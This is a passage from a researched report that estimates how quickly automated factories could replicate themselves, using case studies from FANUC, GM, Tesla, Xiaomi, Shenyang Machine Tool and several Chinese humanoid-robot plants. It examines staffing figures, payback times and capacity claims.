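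A payback time of 2.5 years does not mean that capital would double every 2.5 years. If FANUC could put each new yen of capital to work immediately, growth would compound continuously and the doubling time would be 2.5 × ln 2, or about 1.7 years. But new plants take time to build. If capital starts producing *L* years after FANUC pays for it, and the payback time is *T*, the growth rate *g* satisfies

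*g* = e^(−*gL*) / *T*.

With *T* at 2.5 years and *L* at the 16 months that Chikusei took, *g* is about 28 per cent a year, and the doubling time rises to 2.5 years. Paying for construction in stages would shorten the doubling time somewhat. Either way, it is less than half the six or seven years that FANUC's output has taken to double.

A payback time based on FANUC's accounts could be too short or too long. FANUC lists its machinery at only 46 billion yen because accounting rules require it to write down machines that may still work well, and replacing them would cost more. FANUC invested about 744 billion yen over the 11 years to March 2026, some of it in land, and using that figure instead of the 426 billion would raise the payback time from 2.5 years to 3.6. But FANUC could also produce more with its existing plants, which would shorten the payback time. Its profits depend on selling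 robots at today's prices, and a company that made many times more robots would have to charge less or find another use for them.

The calculation leaves out the rest of the supply chain. On the same wage assumption, FANUC spends about 60 per cent of its revenue on parts, materials and services from other firms. Reinvesting its value added would double FANUC only if those firms could double their deliveries at the same prices. A full copy would also have to include their factories, and replication would take longer if chip plants, steelworks and power stations need more capital than FANUC does for each yen of value they add.

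The calculation also leaves out labour. If FANUC reinvested only its profit, it would still be paying its workers, and it would have to hire and train another 10,000 people for the first doubling and 20,000 for the second. Reinvesting wages too assumes that machines have replaced those workers at no cost, but FANUC would have to build those machines. FANUC also doesn't make buildings, which account for about 80 per cent of the 426 billion yen, although some of them are offices, laboratories and showrooms.

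## Plants that tried to remove people and kept or rehired them

FANUC still uses people for assembly and inspection, and other manufacturers that tried to eliminate workers have also kept or rehired some. Their reasons matter for replication because a factory that needs even a few workers cannot copy itself without more of them.

### Yamazaki and IBM

In 1981 Yamazaki, now known as Mazak, was showing foreign visitors a machine-tool plant at Oguchi, near Nagoya, that ran all night with no workers. Hazelhurst's *Japan builds factory with no workers* reports that six people worked on each of two shifts, and that four of the 12 were computer technicians. The workers went home at midnight, and the machines ran for another eight hours. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a night watchman patrolling with a flashlight while machines milled eight-ton castings in the dark.

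Yamazaki's marketing manager said that a conventional factory would need 250 workers a shift, which would imply that the plant had removed about 98 per cent of the labour. The company had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was offering to build unmanned factories for foreign customers at about $20 million each. The figure may also omit workers who assembled the lathes, since Time describes machining at night and neither account mentions robots doing the assembly.

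The Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On* reports that Yamazaki's plant in Kentucky also ran unstaffed from midnight to 8 a.m., but that the company kept people for intricate jobs machines could not do. If a machine could not correct a fault by itself, it shut down until morning. Yamazaki could therefore lose most of a night's output to a fault soon after midnight, but presumably found this cheaper than paying a night crew.

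In the 1980s, IBM's managers expected to assemble products such as computer printers with no people. *Working Without Workers* (The Wall Street Journal, 2002) quotes one of them, Steve Ward, as saying that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". Ward gave no figures, so his remark doesn't show how steeply the cost rose. IBM got more for its money by designing products that were easier to assemble. Simpler products also make hand assembly cheaper, which weakens the case for replacing the people who remain. When IBM brought robots into its typewriter plant in Lexington, Kentucky, it retrained workers and laid off none of the 6,000 employees.

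### General Motors

General Motors (GM) made the most expensive attempt, and later accounts have confused two of its plants. GM intended to run its Vanguard axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, lights-out. At Detroit-Hamtramck, which assembled luxury cars, GM planned from the start to employ 4,500 workers alongside 260 robots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985).

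*A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* (Armstrong and Shah, 2023) describes a plan for 4,000 robots at Saginaw, then describes robots that spray-painted one another and tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs. But the Saginaw plant, called Vanguard, made axles and had no car bodies to paint. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) traces the painting story to Hamtramck, citing Maryann Keller's book *Rude Awakening*. Vanguard had just over 50 robots, according to *GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008).

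Later accounts also inflate the cost. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) says GM spent that much on automation over ten years. But Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* quotes GM's finance chief as saying in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on its whole car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion by the end of 1989. The $90 billion therefore looks like a decade's total capital spending, including new models and ordinary buildings. Vanguard's equipment cost $52 million and the Hamtramck plant cost $500 million, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*.

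GM designed Vanguard for 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. As at Yamazaki, machining was the easier part. *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reports that in April 1988, about 18 months after the first axles, the machining area was fully operational but the assembly area had barely reached the commissioning stage. GM had not yet built the system that would gather the parts for each axle into a kit. The plant could switch between axle designs in under ten minutes, but only between designs its engineers had prepared for. GM closed the plant in August 1992 without ever running it lights-out, though other GM plants adopted some of its techniques.

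Software caused some of Hamtramck's trouble. Lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for errors, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. According to the University of Texas at Austin, the monitoring system produced more data than workers had time to read, and the plant was still running at half its capacity a year after it opened. In late 1986, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* that two of GM's newest automated plants employed substantially more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older plants.

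Robert Lutz, a former executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, blamed the way GM accounted for labour. In its accounts, GM treated production workers' wages as the cost to cut, so it replaced those workers with higher-paid technicians and with machinery so expensive that it made a return only when running at full capacity.

Hamtramck improved after its managers removed the technology that did not work. Productivity rose 65 per cent between 1986 and 1991, although the managers gave most of the credit to employees' involvement. By about 2001 the plant had more than 1,100 robots, four times the original number, and 3,377 hourly workers, according to Automotive Design & Production. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) reports that GM added more than 50 FANUC collaborative robots there in 2026 to attach components on the assembly lines. The plant had recently laid off over 1,000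 people, but *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers* (Long, 2026) attributes the layoffs mainly to weak demand for electric vehicles.

GM's record is weak evidence about the limits of machines, because the company also had trouble managing its plants, and a better-run company might have got more out of the same robots. GM's joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California, used relatively simple equipment and had the highest productivity and quality of any of GM's American plants.

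### Philips and Tesla

Philips' shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, is famous for having 128 robots and only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. Tilley calls the nine "production workers", which makes the plant sound emptier. Markoff (2012), who reported from Drachten in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, gives the same number of robot arms but several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at Philips' plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand. Both counts could be right if the nine were only the inspectors. *Philips to slash Drachten jobs, shift production to Indonesia* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports 1,700 employees at the wider Drachten site, which also makes electric toothbrushes.

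Unlike many automated plants, the Drachten line copes well with variety. Philips makes some 600 shaver models, and the mix changes almost daily (Sprovieri, 2012, *Robots Help Philips Shave Assembly Costs*). A hopper drops loose parts onto a tray, which shakes to spread them out. A camera finds the parts that are lying the right way up, a robot picks them off, and the tray shakes again. To switch to a new part, someone pours it into the hopper and changes the vision program, which the supplier says takes a few minutes. Older feeders often need new hardware for each shape of part.

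Tesla tried to automate final assembly of the Model 3 car at its Fremont factory. *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* (Gardner Business Media) reports that Tesla expected this to lower costs, but costs rose. In the first quarter of 2018, Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week. *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Musk called "excessive automation" a mistake that April and wrote that "humans are underrated".

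Tesla removed a network of conveyor belts that Musk said had never worked, abandoned some other automation and took on more skilled workers, but it did not go back to building cars by hand. According to Business Standard, Musk said the robots were only one cause of the delay.

### Why the last workers cost the most

The jobs that stayed with people in these plants and others like them often involved flexible or delicate parts. At a solar-panel factory in California that Markoff visited, robots strung the cells together and sealed them under glass, while people trimmed excess material, threaded wires and put a handful of screws into each frame. Bran Ferren, a roboticist he interviewed, gave wiggling a radiator into place and slipping on a hose as examples of such work. Wires and hoses bend when a robot touches them, so they may not be where it is programmed to find them. Armstrong and Shah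 report that Chinese electronics makers who tried robots for delicate assembly found that the robots often broke the components.

Other jobs are hard to automate because they seldom come up, or never come up twice in the same form. The Wall Street Journal describes a small machine shop that ran well unattended until it took an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die broke, and the machine could not alert anyone. The damage wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter. Someone standing nearby could have stopped the machine, but would have had nothing to do on most nights.

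The economics of such jobs follow from how often they occur. If we count only the wages saved,

payback time = cost of automating a task / (times a year × hours each time × hourly wage).

Markoff cites an automation consultant's example in which a $250,000 robot system replaces two machine operators who each earn $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 2.5 years. If a system at the same price only cleared one kind of jam, which takes a worker ten minutes once a week, it would save $217 a year at the same pay, about $25 an hour, and take more than 1,100 years to pay for itself. To pay for itself in 2.5 years, it would have to cost no more than about $540.

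A full-time worker could handle about 230 jobs of this kind. Automating one of them saves ten minutes a week, but the factory still needs the worker. Replacing the worker would require automating all 230, which at $250,000 each would cost about $58 million, compared with $125,000 to replace each of the first two operators.

The real gap is smaller, because one system can often deal with several related faults, and a company with many identical lines can reuse the design. A factory that copied itself could also reuse each solution, though it would still have to build the equipment for every copy. But the cost of replacing each additional worker will rise in almost any plant, because companies automate the frequent and uniform tasks first.

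A company that keeps its last workers has learned only that they cost less than automating their jobs. An AI system with nobody to hire would have to compare the cost of automating a job with the value of everything the line makes, because the line would eventually stop if the job went undone. Some automation that was too expensive for IBM could then be worth paying for. Cost is a weaker explanation for the failures at GM and Tesla, where the machines did some of their main tasks badly.

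### What AI would have to do

All these plants relied on machines that engineers had to program or set up for each case. A robot that could look at an unfamiliar jam and work out how to clear it would lower the cost, because a single robot could do all 230 jobs, as the worker does. Before maintenance and power, a $250,000 robot that did everything one $50,000-a-year worker did would pay for itself in five years, or in 20 months if it worked three shifts.

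Some failed attempts at unattended production have later succeeded with better machines. Samuel Pierson, the president of the American gear maker ABA-PGT, tried to run two moulding machines unattended in 1974 but gave up because they could not keep making precise enough parts for hours. In 1993 he saw newer machines that could, and built a separate factory for them. By 2002 it had 14 machines making gears overnight, although people still came in each morning to collect the gears and prepare them for delivery.

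Making robots easier to instruct also appears to save labour. At G&T Manufacturing, a 20-person machine shop in Ohio described by Armstrong and Shah, machinists learned to program the robots themselves and built libraries of instructions to adapt for new parts. One machinist now looks after three machines instead of one, and output per worker has more than tripled. The shop still needs machinists for the hardest part of the work, which is inspecting parts and dealing with problems. Some inspection is now moving to machines too. At the former Hamtramck plant, GM is testing an AI system that checks every weld on every car body, where people used to check four parts a shift.

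AI could remove the last workers only if it made each new job very cheap to learn. The $540 in the example above is about 22 hours of a worker's pay, and it has to cover both programming and testing. Armstrong and Shah argue that switching an automated system to a new task often costs much more than switching a team of people, partly because outside specialists have to reprogram and retest it. AI could write the program, but someone or something would still have to check that it worked, and there are few chances to test a program for a fault that happens once a year.

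The robot would also have to be reliable enough that nobody needed to stand by. In the earlier example of a 200-station line, it would have to clear 99.5 per cent of faults for the line to have an even chance of running unattended for a month. And it would have to recognise the faults it could not handle. Yamazaki's machines limited the damage by shutting down, but a robot that attempted a bad repair could turn a jam into a broken machine.

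Software alone will not fix a fault that the robot cannot reach. The robot arms at Drachten worked inside glass cages, each at its own station. Clearing jams around a whole plant would take robots that can move about, reach inside other machines and feel what they are gripping.

Finally, robots would have to take over the technicians' work, including repairs to other robots. Otherwise the labour would move from the production line to the maintenance department, as Lutz saw at GM.

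## China's dark factories: phones, machine tools and robot arms

Robots may now be able to do the jobs that GM and Tesla had to leave to people. China is the obvious place to check, since it installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world's total, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Its newest dark factories include a phone plant, a machine-tool maker's workshops and an ore-processing plant. Most of the published figures on them come from the companies or state media, and the few foreigners who have seen inside were guests.

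### Xiaomi's phone plant

Xiaomi, which makes phones, home appliances and cars, opened a phone plant in Beijing's Changping district in February 2024 (Xinhua, *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing*, 2024). Mass production began that July. *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024) gives the cost as 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) and the capacity as 10 million phones a year.

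Xiaomi's marketing promised one phone per second, and articles such as BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* repeated the claim. That rate would produce 31.5 million phones a year. As SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* points out, the stated 10 million a year is one phone every 3.15 seconds, assuming the plant never stops.

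Visitors have since heard a slower rate, one phone every six seconds. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, gives about 600 phones an hour for the whole plant, or at most 5.3 million a year. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, gives 600 an hour for a single line. At that rate, two lines running almost nonstop would reach the plant's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year. But the plant has 11 lines, which together could make 58 million a year, or 10 million if they ran for about four hours a day. Either most of the lines do only part of the work, or the plant has far more machinery than it would need if it ran around the clock.

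The plant is also less automated than its publicity suggests. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated". New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* described production lines with no humans, although it also mentions a few people in a control room. Xiaomi puts the automation rate of the whole line at 81 per cent. None of these accounts explains what that percentage measures. If it is the share of steps automated, about 40 of the more than 200 steps in making a phone still need a person. Lei's claim could still be true, because Xiaomi decides which processes are "key".

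The staffing figures are more informative. Schmidt compares a line at Changping with a conventional one. Dividing each line's workforce by its hourly output gives the labour needed per phone.

| | Conventional line | Changping line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Employees | about 450 | 220 |
| Phones an hour | 300 | 600 |
| Labour per phone | 90 minutes | 22 minutes |

The labour figures assume that all the employees work at the same time. If they work in shifts, both figures are too high, but Changping still needs only about a quarter of the labour as long as the two lines use the same shift pattern. The appliance maker Gree reports a similar saving. According to the Xinhua article *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026), one of Gree's air-conditioner lines in Zhuhai needed over 70 people before automation and now needs 20, with an automation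 rate of 80 per cent. Even with savings this large, Changping would have about 2,400 people on its lines if each of the 11 had 220 employees.

Some of them load components into the machines that assemble circuit boards, and others move finished phones to the packaging equipment (Duc, 2026, *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*). Schmidt describes people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room. Zhakiyanova describes workers in bright white halls who inspect phones and step in when something goes wrong. Xiaomi told Chiang (2025, *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds*) that its yield, the share of phones made without faults, is 99 per cent. At 600 phones an hour, each line would still produce six faulty ones an hour, which people or machines have to repair or scrap.

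Chiang, who writes for Malaysia's state news agency, joined the first visit Xiaomi arranged for foreign media, in December 2025. The visitors' reports confirm that robots do much of the work and that people are still there. They are weaker evidence for the numbers, because Xiaomi hosted the visits and supplied the figures. It also banned photography inside the plant, and the line it opened for Schmidt's tour was about 100 metres long, not 310. *Immersion Day at Xiaomi* (Basnet, 2025) describes a tour by Tsinghua University students and professors in April 2025 but gives no staffing figures. Nobody seems to have counted the workers independently or watched a night shift, and no visitor reports any part of the plant running unattended.

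Xiaomi's latest claims are about stoppages, which largely determine how long a factory can run unattended. In September 2026 Lei described a system called iBrain that adjusts the machines. *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026) reports that engineers used to spend about four hours on the settings for fitting a phone's back cover, which must leave a gap of no more than 0.05 mm on either side, and that iBrain now proposes settings within two minutes. Lei also said that finding and fixing a fault on the line now takes three minutes, down from two hours.

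If a line stopped once a day, that change would cut the lost time from about 8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Lei's figures don't show who makes the repair. Even if software identifies a broken part in seconds, the line still has to wait for someone to replace it. An average of three minutes suggests that most faults are wrong settings, or that a technician is nearby.

Most of a phone arrives at Changping ready-made. In the published descriptions, production starts when machines place electronic components on circuit boards. Robots then reinforce the boards with steel plates and cushioning, the line fits the back covers, and the finished phones go through a long series of tests. None of the descriptions includes a stage that makes chips, screens, cameras or batteries.

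Xiaomi says it developed 96.8 per cent of the plant's hardware itself. This figure describes who designed the machines, so it doesn't measure closure, which depends on what the plant can make. Accounts of the figure also differ. SlashGear applies it only to packaging equipment, while Duc writes that Xiaomi manufactured the hardware as well. Even if Xiaomi built every machine, it didn't build them in the phone plant, which makes phones rather than the equipment needed for a second plant.

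Changping grew out of a pilot plant in Yizhuang, another part of Beijing, which TechSpot dates to 2019. China Daily's *Era of 24/7 unattended output is here* (2021) described the pilot as a dark factory that could make one million phones a year, with machines doing most of the steps. Growing from one million to 10 million phones a year takes 3.3 doublings, so capacity doubled about every year and a half between 2019 and mid-2024. The stated capacity was still 10 million in early 2026, and measuring to that date gives a doubling time of about two years.

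This is much faster than FANUC's six or seven years, but Xiaomi started from a small pilot and did not have to find new customers. Xiaomi shipped 165.2 million phones in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so Changping at full capacity would supply only 6 per cent of them. Xiaomi could fill it by moving production from factories it did not own.

Most accounts also give the 10 million as capacity, and a new plant can produce far less than its capacity. The electronics company TCL spent nearly 2 billion yuan on an air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou that can make eight million units a year, but Xinhua reports that TCL expects to make only about four million there in 2026.

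### Machine tools that make parts for machine tools

Machine tools are closer to replication than phones because they can cut parts for other machine tools. Shenyang Machine Tool, a state-owned company in north-east China, had turned three workshops into dark factories by September 2026, according to the Xinhua report *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026).

The workshop they visited machines large parts, including lathe beds, the heavy bases that keep a lathe's other parts aligned. It has more than ten gantry machining centres, which carry the cutting tool on a bridge over the work. Automatic carts bring the pieces to the machines, and mechanical arms grip and clamp them. After cutting, the pieces go through cleaning, buffer storage and inspection. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (邹, 2026), by another Xinhua reporter, describes a night-shift inspector in a monitoring room beside the workshop, watching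 the machines' temperature and spindle condition and the position of each piece.

Before the change, one worker could look after one or two machines at most and had to load and unload them by hand. Ten machines would therefore have needed five to ten people per shift. Neither report gives the current number. People evidently still enter the workshop, because its AI safety system raises an alarm if it detects someone smoking.

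Wang Xianchun, who runs the lathe-bed line, says that production efficiency has risen by 50 per cent but doesn't say how the company measures it. The figure seems unlikely to be output per worker, because replacing even five machine operators with one inspector would raise that fivefold. It is more plausibly output per machine, which would rise by 50 per cent if the same machines ran for 24 hours a day instead of 16, though a factory can make that gain only once.

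Speeding up one workshop also has a limited effect on how fast the company can make a whole lathe. Suppose that the workshop accounts for a share *f* of the production time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, while everything else stays the same. The new production time, as a share of the old, is

(1 − *f*) + *f* / 1.5.

If *f* is one-fifth, the total falls by only about 7 per cent, and it would fall by only 20 per cent even if the workshop took no time. Faster replication would require similar gains in casting, assembly and the production of every other part. Neither Xinhua report describes automated casting or assembly at Shenyang.

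The company does make some of its own production machinery. It developed high-precision gantry machining centres that, according to 邹, were the basis for its automated lines. But *辽宁打造机床核心功能部件研发制造平台* (于, 2026) reports that China has long depended on imports for the core parts of high-end machine tools. In June 2026 Shenyang Machine Tool and Dalian Machine Tool launched a joint company to make such parts, including spindles, guides and the screws that move a machine's axes. The joint company has a factory in each city, which supports the NASA team's point that filling a gap in closure takes more machines.

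Shenyang's programme began in 2021, so converting three workshops, alongside other upgrades, took about five years. All of this comes from a state news agency quoting a state-owned company, and no independent visitor appears to have confirmed the staffing or the 50 per cent figure.

### An ore plant with its operators 2 km away

A system that copied itself from raw materials would also have to process ore. The steelmaker Ansteel has a dark factory for this at its subsidiary Guanbaoshan Mining, in the same province as Shenyang. 武 and 洪 describe two large ball mills, rotating drums that grind ore with steel balls. One kind of robot patrols the plant to inspect the equipment, and another cleans. The staff sit in a control centre 2 km away and can run the whole process from there.

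The plant's operators have therefore left the floor but still have jobs. The report doesn't give the number of people who worked there before or the number who work in the control centre now, so we can't tell how much labour the plant has saved. It also doesn't cover repairs. The steel balls and linings in ball mills wear out, and a patrol robot that finds a worn part can't necessarily replace it.

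Moving the operators could make it easier for AI to replace them, even if it saves no labour. An operator 2 km away knows only what the sensors and cameras show and acts only by sending commands to machines, so software could in principle do the same job without a body. Cleaning camera lenses at Changping, or relining a mill, also requires hands. Two plants with equally large staffs could therefore differ greatly in how close they are to running without people.

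### ABB's robot plant in Shanghai

ABB, a Swiss-based engineering group, has used robots to make robot arms in Shanghai. In October 2018 it announced a new $150 million plant there, which it intended to open by the end of 2020. Construction began in September 2019 and overlapped with the pandemic, and the plant did not open until December 2022. By comparison, FANUC's Chikusei plant took 16 months from announcement to production.

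ABB replaced the usual fixed assembly line with separate cells, and self-driving vehicles carry parts between them. Robots are used for driving screws, assembly and moving materials. ABB originally also planned for people and collaborative robots to work closely together assembling small parts, much as they do at FANUC. These descriptions come from ABB, and readers can't tell from its phrase "robots making robots" how many people help.

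China's "metal and machinery" industry installed 78,700 robots in 2025, according to the federation's figures in China Daily. That was 44 per cent more than the year before and 22 per cent of the national total. The share is only a rough guide to how many robots are used to make machines, because the category includes makers of ordinary metal goods and excludes electronics firms that supply robot makers. The electronics industry installed the most robots, at 96,400.

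### What the official counts measure

Articles about dark factories often quote the Chinese government's totals for "smart factories", which run to tens of thousands but are not counts of plants that run without workers. The government has four levels of smart factory, and its criteria concern digitisation. For the basic level, *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件（2025年版）* (2025) requires real-time collection of core data, automation of key production steps and computerised management, all of which a plant with a full workforce can have. Companies assess themselves at this level, under an industry ministry notice, *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025).

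The 2026 criteria for "pioneer", the top level, require a factory to use AI in at least 60 per cent of application scenarios, according to *北京项目首次入选领航级智能工厂培育名单* (徐, 2026). *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the latest totals for the two highest levels.

| Level | Factories | Date of count | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | over 56,000 | Early September 2026 | Digital equipment and network connections |
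| Advanced | over 13,000 | End of September 2026 | Digital processes linked across the business |
| Excellence | over 750 | December 2026 | The same, with more "intelligent" systems |
| Pioneer | 49 | December 2026 | Wide use of AI and world-leading performance |

Even a pioneer factory can have many people on the floor. Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, which reached that level in 2026, has more than 700 robots, and the company reports an automation rate of 91 per cent. Shenyang Machine Tool has three dark workshops but reached only the lower excellence level, in 2025.

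The totals are also a poor measure of growth. In autumn 2026 the government added 34 pioneer factories in one annual round, raising the total from 15 to 49. Treating this as a growth rate would give a doubling time of about seven months, but many of the 34 could already have been running for years.

Under the pioneer criteria, plants are supposed to develop processes and equipment, for instance as "mother factories", and pass them on to others. TCL similarly plans to use its Guangzhou plant as the model for new ones in Thailand and Pakistan. Reusing a proven design saves engineers much of the work they did the first time, so a second plant should need less human input than the first. TCL will still need people to put up the buildings and install the machines.

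## Humanoid robot factories in 2026

Makers of humanoid robots hope their robots will be able to walk to a jammed machine and take over from the worker at the next bench, neither of which a fixed robot arm can do. If they succeed, humanoids could staff the factory that builds them, which would bring it closer to replication than a plant that makes phones or fixed arms. By late 2026 several Chinese plants could each make 10,000 or more humanoids a year, but people were still helping to assemble them.

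### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese robot maker UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, under the slogan "robots making robots". Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the plant mainly makes Walker S and Cruzr humanoids for industrial use, and that some of these robots work there.

Those jobs are in logistics. Two Cruzr models, the Y1 and the S2, work alongside human operators, unstacking boxes of parts, stacking them on pallets, loading them and moving them around the plant. 张 and 刘 (2026) add in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* that the robots use 3D vision to handle boxes that have shifted and stacks of different shapes. An arm that only repeated a programmed movement would miss a box that had slid a few centimetres.

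UBTECH uses other equipment for assembly: collaborative arms, driverless carts, benches that rotate 360 degrees, and power-assisted manipulators, which typically take the weight of a part while a person guides it into place. According to 张 and 刘, the aim was to spare workers from carrying heavy parts that are awkward to fit. People therefore probably still do much of the fitting, although UBTECH has not said how many work there.

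UBTECH's humanoids do not reach even phase A of the NASA team's scheme, in which a robot assembles its own duplicate. They only bring parts to the people and machines that do the assembling. FANUC's arms do a larger share of the work of making new FANUC arms, especially in machining.

Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds. An automatic system supplies the right screw, sets the torque and records the result, to prevent missed or overtightened screws. To finish a robot every ten minutes, the plant has to drive more than three screws a second. If each screw took five seconds, about 17 screwdrivers would have to run continuously.

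*Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) reports that every finished robot is then tested for more than four hours and has its outer surface inspected in a tunnel of lights. At one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 must be under test at any moment. For robots that come off the line late in a shift, the test must either continue after the workers have gone home or wait until the next day. An automated store has room for 112 robots, about 19 hours' production at full speed.

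### What a capacity of 10,000 means

UBTECH puts the plant's planned capacity at more than 10,000 robots a year. At one robot every ten minutes, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours. A plant that works one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year has 2,000 hours, so UBTECH could reach 10,000 without any unattended production, even if it lost a sixth of the time to stoppages. If the plant ran continuously, it would make about 52,600 robots a year.

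A month before UBTECH's plant opened, People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) described another with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, although UBTECH calls its own plant the first of its kind. The other plant is in Foshan, near Guangzhou, and belongs to a joint venture between Leju Robotics and an equipment manufacturer. Shenzhen Government Online reports that it makes one robot every 30 minutes and that Leju also runs a smaller pilot line in Shenzhen.

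| Plant | Time between robots | Stated yearly capacity | Hours needed to reach it | Robots a year if it never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10 minutes | over 10,000 | about 1,670 | 52,600 |
| Leju, Foshan | 30 minutes | 10,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Leju, Shenzhen (pilot) | 2 hours | 500 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 4,400 |

Leju needs two or three shifts a day to make as many robots as UBTECH could make in one, so two plants with the same stated capacity can differ by a factor of three in how fast they build robots.

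Foshan also shows more clearly what people do. A worker collects parts from a cabinet that opens after an identity check, and the system weighs and counts the remaining parts, down to a single washer. Driverless vehicles take the parts to separate workstations for arms, legs, torsos and heads, where technicians assemble them with the help of automated equipment. Technicians then give each finished robot a firm push to test its balance. Li Deping, who researches AI at Jinan University, says that the industry has no common standards for components, so each model needs its own calibration of movement and force. Engineers have to repeat this work for every new design.

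UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which is 18 per cent of what the Liuzhou plant could make in six months at its stated capacity. Gasgoo's growth figure implies that UBTECH sold only about 45 in the same months of 2025. Sales would have to double between two and three more times to fill the plant.

UBTECH also reported selling 16,123 humanoids in total, but about 94 per cent were smaller models. Its full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, or roughly 640,000 yuan ($96,000) for each one sold. If a robot at that price could do everything a $50,000-a-year worker does, it would pay for itself in about two years, leaving aside power and maintenance. The Cruzr robots at Liuzhou do only part of such a job, and Chinese factory workers earn much less than $50,000 a year.

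### What humanoid factories buy

An engineer at the Chinese steelmaker Shougang told People's Daily Online that a humanoid typically contains 40 to 50 motors. A year's production of 10,000 robots would therefore need 400,000 to 500,000 motors, as many as about 75,000 six-jointed industrial arms. That is well over half the initial capacity of FANUC's Mibu site, although Mibu's motors are larger. A humanoid assembly plant can be fairly small and cheap because much of the manufacturing is done elsewhere, in motor factories like Mibu and in the plants that make reducers and chips.

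Raw material is a smaller problem. Shougang estimates that 10,000 humanoids need about 100 tonnes of electrical steel, the magnetic steel inside motors, and China made 19.63 million tonnes of it in 2025. But compact motors work best with sheet only 0.2 mm thick, and Shougang's researchers spent a year developing a suitable steel, with more than 600 trial formulations and over ten rounds of industrial trials. Even a robot factory that could double every month would have had to wait for that work to finish.

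Some of the supply chain is not automated at all. In a Shanghai workshop, a worker sews the padded suits that protect humanoids' joints when they fall.

### PrimeBOT's 37 days

PrimeBOT has the fastest reported growth of these companies. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) says that its daily assembly capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, which means it doubled about every eight days. At that rate, capacity would have passed eight billion robots a day within another seven months.

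PrimeBOT belongs to Swancor, a composite-materials company in which AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, bought a controlling stake in 2025. Yicai Global's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* reports that PrimeBOT launched two consumer robots on 20 September 2026 and had made 10,000 by 8 November. The Q1 is a folding humanoid 88 cm tall, and the T1 can switch between a humanoid form with wheeled legs and a four-legged one. Both start at 19,999 yuan, about $3,000 (Zhang 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Both are home companions and are not used to build other robots.

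Contract manufacturers assemble humanoid robots. One is Lens Technology (蓝思科技), which also makes parts for phones and other electronics. 证券时报's *蓝思科技与上纬新材在WAIC正式签约 达成首期规划万台级机器人的产线合作* reports that Lens signed a contract in July 2026 to machine parts, make joint modules and assemble complete robots. Lens moved into a site in Kunshan, near Shanghai, in late August and finished its first robot there in late September.

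DoNews' *当机器人遇上中国制造* (2026) describes the Kunshan plant on the day of the 10,000th robot. Workers assembled hips and waists, driverless vehicles brought materials, and dozens of finished robots marched on treadmills. Before assembly, arm and leg modules run for about half an hour in a test to reveal loose fittings. The first-time pass rate for complete robots is 89 per cent, so at 240 robots a day about 26 need more work.

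Automation cannot explain much of this growth, because much of the equipment had yet to arrive. At the end of October, 蓝思科技 said that its semi-automatic and fully automatic equipment was still coming in, according to a record of an investors' visit to Kunshan (*2026年10月30日投资者关系活动记录表*, 2026). The company treats "robots making robots" as a goal that will need a mature process and larger volumes.

The eight-day figure also exaggerates how fast PrimeBOT as a whole was growing. PrimeBOT made 5,000 robots in the 35 days after the launch, assuming none were made earlier, and another 5,000 in the next 14 days. Its average output therefore rose from about 143 robots a day to 357, a doubling time of two and a half weeks. Since 357 is more than the capacity figure of 240 a day, that figure probably describes Kunshan alone. Any new site starts near zero, so its early growth rate depends heavily on which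 day the count begins.

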